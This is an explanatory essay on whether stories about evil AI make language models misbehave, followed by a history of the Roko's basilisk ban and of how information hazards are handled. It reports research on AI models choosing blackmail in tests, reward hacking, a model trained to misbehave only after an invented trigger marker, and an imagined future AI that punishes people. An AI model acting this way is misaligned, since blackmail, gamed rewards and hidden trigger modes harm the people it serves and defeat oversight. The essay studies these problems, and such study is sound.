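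None of this shows that stories about evil AI caused the blackmail, because the researchers didn't retrain the model without those stories. Another remedy used no stories about AI. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advised people facing ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test. Since training on advice also reduced misbehaviour, the success of good stories is weak evidence of where the blackmail came from.

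Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public version, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 on similar scenarios and changed many other things in later models, so the improvement can't be due to better stories alone.

### What later training leaves behind

Models sold to the public go through far more post-training than Tice's did. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes preliminary experiments that trained a model similar to o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, on Tice's documents. The documents about bad AI made the model behave worse in situations similar to those they described. The effect tended to disappear once the model had also learned to reason through problems.

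Documents used earlier in training may matter more when later training can be interpreted in more than one way. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about the principles they should follow, then gave both the same training in good behaviour. The models could end up with different values.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how firmly such lessons hold in models of up to about 110 billion parameters. In the main experiment, a model read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who put a charter of rules before profit. It was then trained to assign crews to trading voyages, using 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with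 164 of the examples changed to favour profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13 per cent. In conversation, the second model endorsed the charter about as often as the first.

A small amount of later training can therefore outweigh a large amount of earlier training on text. This is discouraging for companies that hope stories about well-behaved AI will keep AI safe, since such stories may not help much if later training rewards bad behaviour by mistake. It also suggests that stories about dangerous AI have little influence on a model whose later training clearly rewards good behaviour. Tice's group, Geodesic Research, now suspects that the most important source of misalignment may be reinforcement learning on long tasks. The group says that leading AI companies already use its method, but calls it "not a one-size-fits-all solution".

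### Removing, marking or adding text

Keeping frightening text about AI out of the training data might not prevent the behaviour it describes, because a model that has never read about reward hacking may still discover it when a badly designed task rewards it. A commenter under the LessWrong version of *Alignment Pretraining* argued that such a model would be more likely to become misaligned, because it would lack the context to recognise what was going wrong. It would presumably also be less useful for catching other AIs that cheat. The researchers replied that they did not expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI, though they wrote in the paper that it may make sense to remove some details, such as how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

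A filter can also miss harmful text that seems safe. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), the researcher Owain Evans describes a model that learned harmless facts about somebody's tastes, such as a favourite composer. The facts matched Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him. Checking each fact separately for safety would have revealed nothing wrong.

Marking the text is a less drastic remedy. Website owners can tell the programs that collect training text to stay away, as one commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* urged, though this works only if the companies cooperate. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) proposes that developers keep the text but teach the model to treat it as a special case. The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents saying that AIs may misbehave in a mode that begins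 with an invented marker and behave well everywhere else. According to a summary by Young, one of the researchers, this training could largely confine the misbehaviour to that mode. The model keeps its knowledge of bad behaviour, but a developer would have to prevent anyone else from switching the mode on.

Adding good examples has worked best so far, though it lowered the scores of Tice's models on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points on average. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, complains that we have given AI models thousands of scary bedtime stories and argues for better ones. The better stories don't have to portray AI as safe. Many of Tice's good-AI documents show an AI considering the harmful choice and explain why it decides against it.

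Some people conclude instead that those who worry about AI should say less in public. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a response to the reward-hacking study, advises this only for threats that are highly novel, hard to think of or especially catastrophic. Others feared from the start that the hypothesis would become a "cheap rhetorical cudgel", as one of Turner's readers put it, against anyone who warns about AI. When Anthropic announced its finding in 2026, Elon Musk replied, "So it was Yud's fault?", referring to Yudkowsky, and added, "Maybe me too" (Thubron, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*).

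Musk was joking, but a serious version of the charge depends on how much text it takes to change a model. Tice's bad-AI documents came to about 5.5 billion tokens, as much text as 400,000 essays of 10,000 words each. Training on them raised the rate of bad choices by six percentage points on matching questions and not at all on the others. One more essay would make no measurable difference to a model of that kind, but it might persuade a reader or a legislator. A smaller share of such text might be enough to change a larger model's behaviour, though nobody has established this. Even then, the companies choose the training text and how to train their models afterwards, so they can do far more about the problem than an essayist can by keeping quiet.

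### Hyperstition and the basilisk

Some writers call this kind of loop "hyperstition". The British philosopher Nick Land coined the word in 1995, from "hyper" and "superstition", for an idea whose spread helps make it real. For example, a rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause the failure if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. With AI, stories influence models, which then write stories that later models are trained on.

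The loop could also spread good behaviour. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) discusses a conversation in which Claude speculated about future versions of itself that hyperstition might bring into being. The paper points out that Claude may have read an earlier academic paper on how stories influence the characters a model plays. It also describes how people could spread stories about benevolent AI online so that later models would learn from them. Tice's team put this idea into practice using stories from a group called Hyperstition.

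People have also called Roko's basilisk a hyperstition because, as with self-fulfilling misalignment, describing a bad AI is supposed to help bring it about. But acausal blackmail works only on people who predict it, whereas self-fulfilling misalignment doesn't require anyone to predict or believe anything. A text enters the training data and changes the model, and researchers can measure the change by training another model without that text. Avoiding the text doesn't protect people, because a badly behaved AI could harm those who had never read about it.

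One objection to Roko's argument is that a calculating AI would gain nothing by punishing people for the past. An AI that imitated its training text might punish them anyway, because the AI in the story does. This habit would have to survive all the training that turned a language model into a superintelligence, and the effects of training on documents about bad AI have often faded after much less. Researchers could look for a first sign of the habit by training a model on thousands of retellings of the basilisk, giving it a list of people who had refused to fund its development, and asking what should happen to them, but nobody appears to have tried this.

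## Did banning the discussion help, and how should such ideas be handled?

There are many retellings of the basilisk that a language model could be trained on, partly because Yudkowsky tried to stop people from discussing it. He deleted Roko's post to protect readers, and the deletion became part of the story. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, he later called it "a huge mistake".

### From a deleted post to a comic strip

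Roko posted on 23 July 2010, and Yudkowsky announced in an angry comment, partly in capital letters, that he was banning the post. RationalWiki reports that within four hours he had deleted it along with the whole discussion. In a notice, he asked people to drop the subject and warned that he would ban any comment that raised it. Roko then deleted everything else he had written on the forum and left.

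Some users objected. *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* describes a protest by one user, waitingforgodel, who vowed to increase existential risk by 0.0001 per cent whenever somebody censored a post or comment on LessWrong. The user planned to send emails or make phone calls promoting a law that might do harm, and was building a website to track deleted posts. If the risk is human extinction, 0.0001 per cent of the 6.9 billion people then alive comes to 6,900 expected deaths per deletion, though the percentage was only the user's own guess. Yudkowsky didn't yield, which was at least consistent, since giving in would have rewarded the kind of threat he had just told everyone to ignore.

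Discussion continued on RationalWiki. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a paragraph to the site's LessWrong article describing an idea so horrible that the forum had to censor it, and commented, "Yes they really do believe that." Distressed readers began writing to the editors, who eventually gave the basilisk its own article. For several years this was the main source on the subject. The name "Roko's basilisk" began to trend on Google only in late 2012. Early the next year Yudkowsky opened a Reddit thread where people could discuss the basilisk freely, but he kept the ban on LessWrong.

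Journalists took up the story in 2014. On 15 June a member of the web forum MetaFilter published *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), which quoted RationalWiki at length. Slate published "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" on 17 July. Yudkowsky gave his fullest explanations on Reddit that August, and in November the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk in a strip about an AI in a box.

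Accounts of the ban's length range from "several years" to "over five years". LessWrong published a page on the basilisk on 5 October 2015, and Bensinger announced that month, in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, that the ban was no longer in effect. The ban formally lasted about five years and ten weeks, but it had broken down in practice before then. *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong thread about the comic strip, drew 234 comments, many of them about the basilisk.

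### Yudkowsky's reasons in 2010 and in 2014

In his angry comment, Yudkowsky wrote that he removed the post because it might give people "horrible nightmares" and might give distant superintelligences a motive to follow through on blackmail. He added that Roko had done something that might increase the motive of superintelligences to do "extremely evil things". In the calmer deletion notice, he wrote that the harm to readers would justify removing the post even if everything in it was untrue, "which is hopefully the case".

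In 2014 Yudkowsky said it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right about CEV. He had been afraid that some unknown variant of the argument might work, and he saw no possible benefit to anyone in hearing any version of it. He reasoned that if an idea has no benefits, it doesn't matter how likely it is to be true. He compared posting the basilisk to painting the lethal images from David Langford's fiction on walls. He said he had shouted because he was shocked that someone who thought an idea would get its readers tortured had promptly posted it on the public internet.

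The two accounts agree more than his critics usually acknowledge. Even in 2010 he did not claim that a Friendly AI would torture anybody, and he expected one to protect people from blackmail. The word "hopefully" in the notice suggests that he had neither accepted Roko's argument nor ruled out every version of it, which is roughly what he said four years later.

The two accounts differ in how close the danger seems. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2010 comment would have thought that Roko's post had itself made something terrible more likely. In his later account, the danger lies in variants that nobody had yet thought of. He may have had those in mind from the start, but by 2014 he was recalling a moment of anger after years of ridicule, and nobody can check what he was thinking. The 2010 comment is better evidence of how alarmed he was, and it shows much more alarm than his later talk of a general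 procedure for handling hazards.

His claim that the post could benefit nobody is harder to defend. If Roko's objection to CEV, Yudkowsky's own proposal, was sound, the designers of Friendly AI needed to hear it. One LessWrong commenter also opposed the ban but thought that public discussion had little to offer. If the basilisk was a real danger, the commenter argued, Roko should have raised it in private, and if it wasn't, the argument was transparently bad and didn't need discussion. But people sometimes need to discuss a bad argument, because those it has already frightened need to know what is wrong with it.

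Yudkowsky also had a conflict of interest when he deleted the post, because it objected to CEV, his own proposal. There is no sign that he was trying to protect CEV from criticism, but a moderator who wants to remove an objection to his own work would do better to let somebody else decide.

### What the ban did

The ban removed rebuttals along with the argument. RationalWiki acknowledges that the comments under Roko's post contained extensive refutations, and the discussions that moderators later deleted were also full of counterarguments. Readers who were already frightened therefore had fewer places to find reassurance.

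Deleting the discussion also hid what LessWrong's users thought. Bensinger points out that commenters had promptly rejected Roko's main points, but outsiders couldn't easily see this and users had little opportunity to tell them. Outsiders knew that the forum's founder had banned the subject, and many concluded that the forum's users believed the argument. Ten years after the post, *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* still called it unclear how seriously LessWrong had taken the idea, and gave the ban as the one thing "we do know".

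The conclusion didn't follow, because a moderator can remove a post that he thinks is false, cruel or merely upsetting. In the 2016 survey, 75 people called Roko's argument correct, probably only about one in twenty of those who answered. The survey took place six years after the ban, which was too late to stop the rumour.

Even scholars had to rely on RationalWiki for the deleted post. Beth Singler's article on the basilisk as implicit religion, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, cites the copy kept there. A LessWrong user who replied to *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama* (2022) complained that RationalWiki ranked so high on Google that every journalist who wrote about the forum found the story and repeated it. The user added that some people call this the Streisand effect and "some call it citogenesis".

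The Streisand effect and citogenesis are different processes. The Streisand effect is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued in 2003 to have an aerial photograph of her house removed from an archive of 12,000 pictures of the California coast. People had downloaded the picture six times before the lawsuit, and more than 420,000 visited the site in the month after it. In citogenesis, writers copy a claim from one another until it appears to have many sources. The Streisand effect may explain why people went looking for the basilisk, and citogenesis may explain why so many of them came to believe that Roko had been asking for money.

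The ban still hurts Yudkowsky's reputation. The July 2026 blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* uses it to discredit him as an author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The ban also failed to make Roko's post unavailable, since, as the blog post mentions, the Internet Archive kept the deleted discussions.

Nobody knows how many people would have met the idea if Yudkowsky had left it alone. RationalWiki says that users often posted silly extrapolations of the forum's ideas, and that others nearly always voted them down and ignored them. They might have treated Roko's post the same way. But it contained a vivid story about judgement and hell that many people have since enjoyed retelling, and somebody might well have spread it beyond the forum anyway. One user in the xkcd thread guessed that "probably a hundred more people" had heard of the basilisk because of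 Yudkowsky's reaction. If Slate covered the story because of that reaction, the guess must be far too low.

This case is also weak evidence that bans generally backfire, because people notice censorship mainly when it fails. A commenter under Bensinger's post observed that Reddit's moderators can delete a comment without its author noticing, since the author still sees it. The commenter also said that a bot removed every post about Tesla from Reddit's technology forum for over a year before anyone found out. The basilisk may have become famous because its ban was one of the few that people noticed.

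### Does censorship increase interest?

Researchers have measured this in several settings. In 1973 the psychologist Stephen Worchel and a colleague told students that somebody had censored a speech they expected to hear. This made the students want to hear the speech more and moved their opinions towards the speaker's, although they hadn't heard it. If the same thing happened with the basilisk, the ban made the argument more interesting to outsiders and more believable.

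The effect can be modest outside the laboratory. Uttara Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compared American library loans of banned books with loans of similar books that weren't banned, and found that a ban increased circulation by about 12 per cent on average. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Famous cases like this give a misleading impression of what usually happens, because few people remember the dull books that were banned and stayed obscure.

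Two studies of China suggest that suppression is likely to fail when it takes away something people already use, because they seem to mind losing it much more than never having had it. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that after the government suddenly blocked Instagram in 2014, millions of people acquired software to get round the block. Many then used it to reach political material that the government had been blocking for years. But when Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet, they found that access alone didn't lead the students to seek out politically sensitive news.

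Yudkowsky removed a post that people had already read and were arguing about. Roko had proposed several odd things, including the lottery scheme, and by objecting in capital letters Yudkowsky showed everyone which of them to take seriously. None of these studies concerned a frightening argument on a small forum, so they can't show how many readers the ban attracted. But they fit a warning Bostrom published the following year, that "Clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire", because anyone who notices the attempt may infer that the secret is valuable.

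### Saying nothing

Bostrom advises that "In many cases, the best response is no response", meaning that people should carry on as though the hazard did not exist. For Yudkowsky, this would have meant letting other users refute Roko's post and vote it down. The advice isn't meant for every case. If a laboratory worked out how to make a deadly virus more contagious, publishing the method would be dangerous even if the laboratory acted unconcerned.

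Bostrom also lists milder measures. People can choose not to look for certain kinds of information, or present it in a less harmful form. If the danger comes from knowing only part of something, telling people more may help. The basilisk fits this last case quite well, because a reader who has heard the threat but none of the objections is worse off than one who has heard both, and the ban left many people knowing only the threat.

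A moderator could also remove a post quietly. This attracts less attention at first, but people who find out may feel deceived. After Slate's article appeared, Yudkowsky removed a number of people from LessWrong's Facebook group without warning, several of whom had joined discussions of the article. He said in the xkcd thread that he had been removing everyone whose comments he considered stupid, and that people mocking the basilisk were only some of them. One of the people removed replied that they had spent months wondering what they had done wrong. Another user said the timing looked suspicious.

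### Asking somebody first

A person who thinks of a dangerous idea has to decide whether to publish it before any moderator is involved. In "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why well-meaning people who make this decision alone will publish too often. Suppose that twenty people independently think of the same harmful idea, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is

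1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 per cent.

Each person is right 95 per cent of the time, but the idea probably gets out anyway, because only the most optimistic of them has to be wrong. Now suppose that each of the twenty first consults one other person who is just as reliable, and publishes only if both think it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance falls to

1 − (1 − 0.05^2)^20 ≈ 5 per cent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg conclude that people in this situation should give some weight to what the others would decide, not just to their own judgement. They apply the same reasoning to cases where any one person can block something, since the most pessimistic person then decides for everybody. Both problems arose on LessWrong when Roko published his post and Yudkowsky deleted it within a few hours. Neither appears to have waited for anyone else's opinion.

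Consultation helps much less if the advisers share the author's assumptions. In the example, if each adviser always makes the same mistake as the person asking, the chance of publication stays at 64 per cent. Roko's colleagues at the Singularity Institute might have been no better than he was at judging whether the idea was dangerous or only sounded dangerous. An academic decision theorist who had never heard of CEV would probably have been more useful.

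Private discussion can also give insiders a reason to keep it private. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's observation that in a culture of secrecy "access to deeper secrets conveys higher status", so someone who has been told a frightening idea in confidence may not want to hear that it is worthless.

### Warnings and refutations

One compromise is to leave the material available with a content warning, so that people can avoid it. Victoria Bridgland and colleagues (2023) combined the results of twelve studies and found that warnings did not reduce people's distress at what they went on to see or read, and made them more anxious beforehand. The warnings did not reliably lead people to avoid the material, and in some circumstances made them more likely to look at it.

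The basilisk is an especially bad subject for a warning, because telling people that reading about it may endanger them repeats the most frightening part of the argument. The MetaFilter post included a joke that it might have put "(a perfect future simulation of) you in danger of eternal torture", but this came after the summary, too late for readers to avoid the argument. A plain description at the start would avoid both problems. It could say that the article discusses a thought experiment about torture by a future AI, and that few experts think the argument works. In a 2006 study of television violence, Brad Bushman found that warning labels made programmes more attractive, while labels that only described the content did not.

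Publishing a refutation is a better approach. In the xkcd thread, a user urged LessWrong to put up a page explaining the basilisk without jargon, sarcasm or hurt feelings, and the forum published its own explanation eleven months later. Another user suggested selling plush basilisks to raise funds and offering one to anyone who accused the forum of being terrified. That might have helped LessWrong's reputation, but someone losing sleep over the basilisk needs an explanation more.

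Yudkowsky also objected to refutations, writing in 2014 that experts should never discuss information hazards in public, even to explain why one doesn't work, since somebody might see how to repair it. This is sound advice about weapons, because a chemist who tells a terrorist why his nerve agent failed brings him much closer to one that works. It is less convincing for the basilisk. People have openly proposed many repairs since then, and none has given a future AI a good reason to punish the donors of 2010. A working repair may still exist, but keeping the objections secret would certainly have hurt frightened readers, in order to protect against something nobody has been able to describe.

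Open debate has the same advantage as a refutation, and it can also expose mistakes in the refutation. But the most alarming comment may get the most attention. According to RationalWiki, some of the first people to comment on Roko's post complained that reading it had put them at greater risk, while others explained why it was wrong. A short, calm page that people can find if they look for it avoids this problem and doesn't bring the idea to anyone who wasn't looking. For someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder, reading one page once is also easier than following an ongoing argument.

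Bensinger similarly argues that if it seemed plausible that someone could repair Roko's argument, Yudkowsky should not have scolded Roko in public, because that would draw attention. If it didn't seem plausible, or stopped seeming so after a little analysis, Bensinger sees no good reason to have continued the ban.

### The case against calling it an infohazard

People on forums such as LessWrong commonly shorten "information hazard" to "infohazard". The label can protect a weak argument because it discourages the discussion needed to show what is wrong with it. If critics stay silent, the argument may look unanswerable. RationalWiki quotes the LessWrong user Mitchell Porter, who wrote that the subject became a legend because the forum hurriedly hid it instead of openly asking whether the threat was an illusion.

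The label can also be flattering. One commenter under Bensinger's post noticed that people often pride themselves on thinking dangerous thoughts, and that claiming to be dangerous provides "a comfortable universal argument against opponents". Someone who says his theory is too disturbing for most people flatters himself and explains in advance why they reject it. Yudkowsky accidentally flattered Roko in a similar way. In the comment where he called Roko's post stupid, he also wrote, "You have to be really clever to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought."

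Knowledge that really is dangerous often attracts little attention. Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that much of what a person needs to make nerve gas is not especially secret, but is on "page 425 of volume 3" of a textbook that hardly anyone can follow. Labelling such a page an infohazard would draw attention to something people ignore because it is boring. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, where pointing out public information makes its misuse more likely.

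Defenders of the label can reply that some ideas benefit nobody who hears them. Describing a gruesome accident to a friend who is afraid of flying does only harm, even if the description is true. One user in the xkcd thread wrote that people in the real world eat "basilisks" for breakfast, but "it's not nice to make people read horror stories when they don't want to". This is a good reason not to send the basilisk to an anxious friend, whether or not the argument is sound. But it only counts against spreading the idea to people who haven't heard it, and the ban also applied to people who had heard it and wanted to explain why it was wrong.

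Anyone who uses the label should therefore be able to say what harm they expect and how it would happen. If someone warns that a file explains how to make a nerve agent, others can keep it from the public and have a chemist check the claim. But when the warning is only that an idea will hurt anyone who understands it, people can't judge the danger without reading the idea, and the warning makes many of them want to read it.
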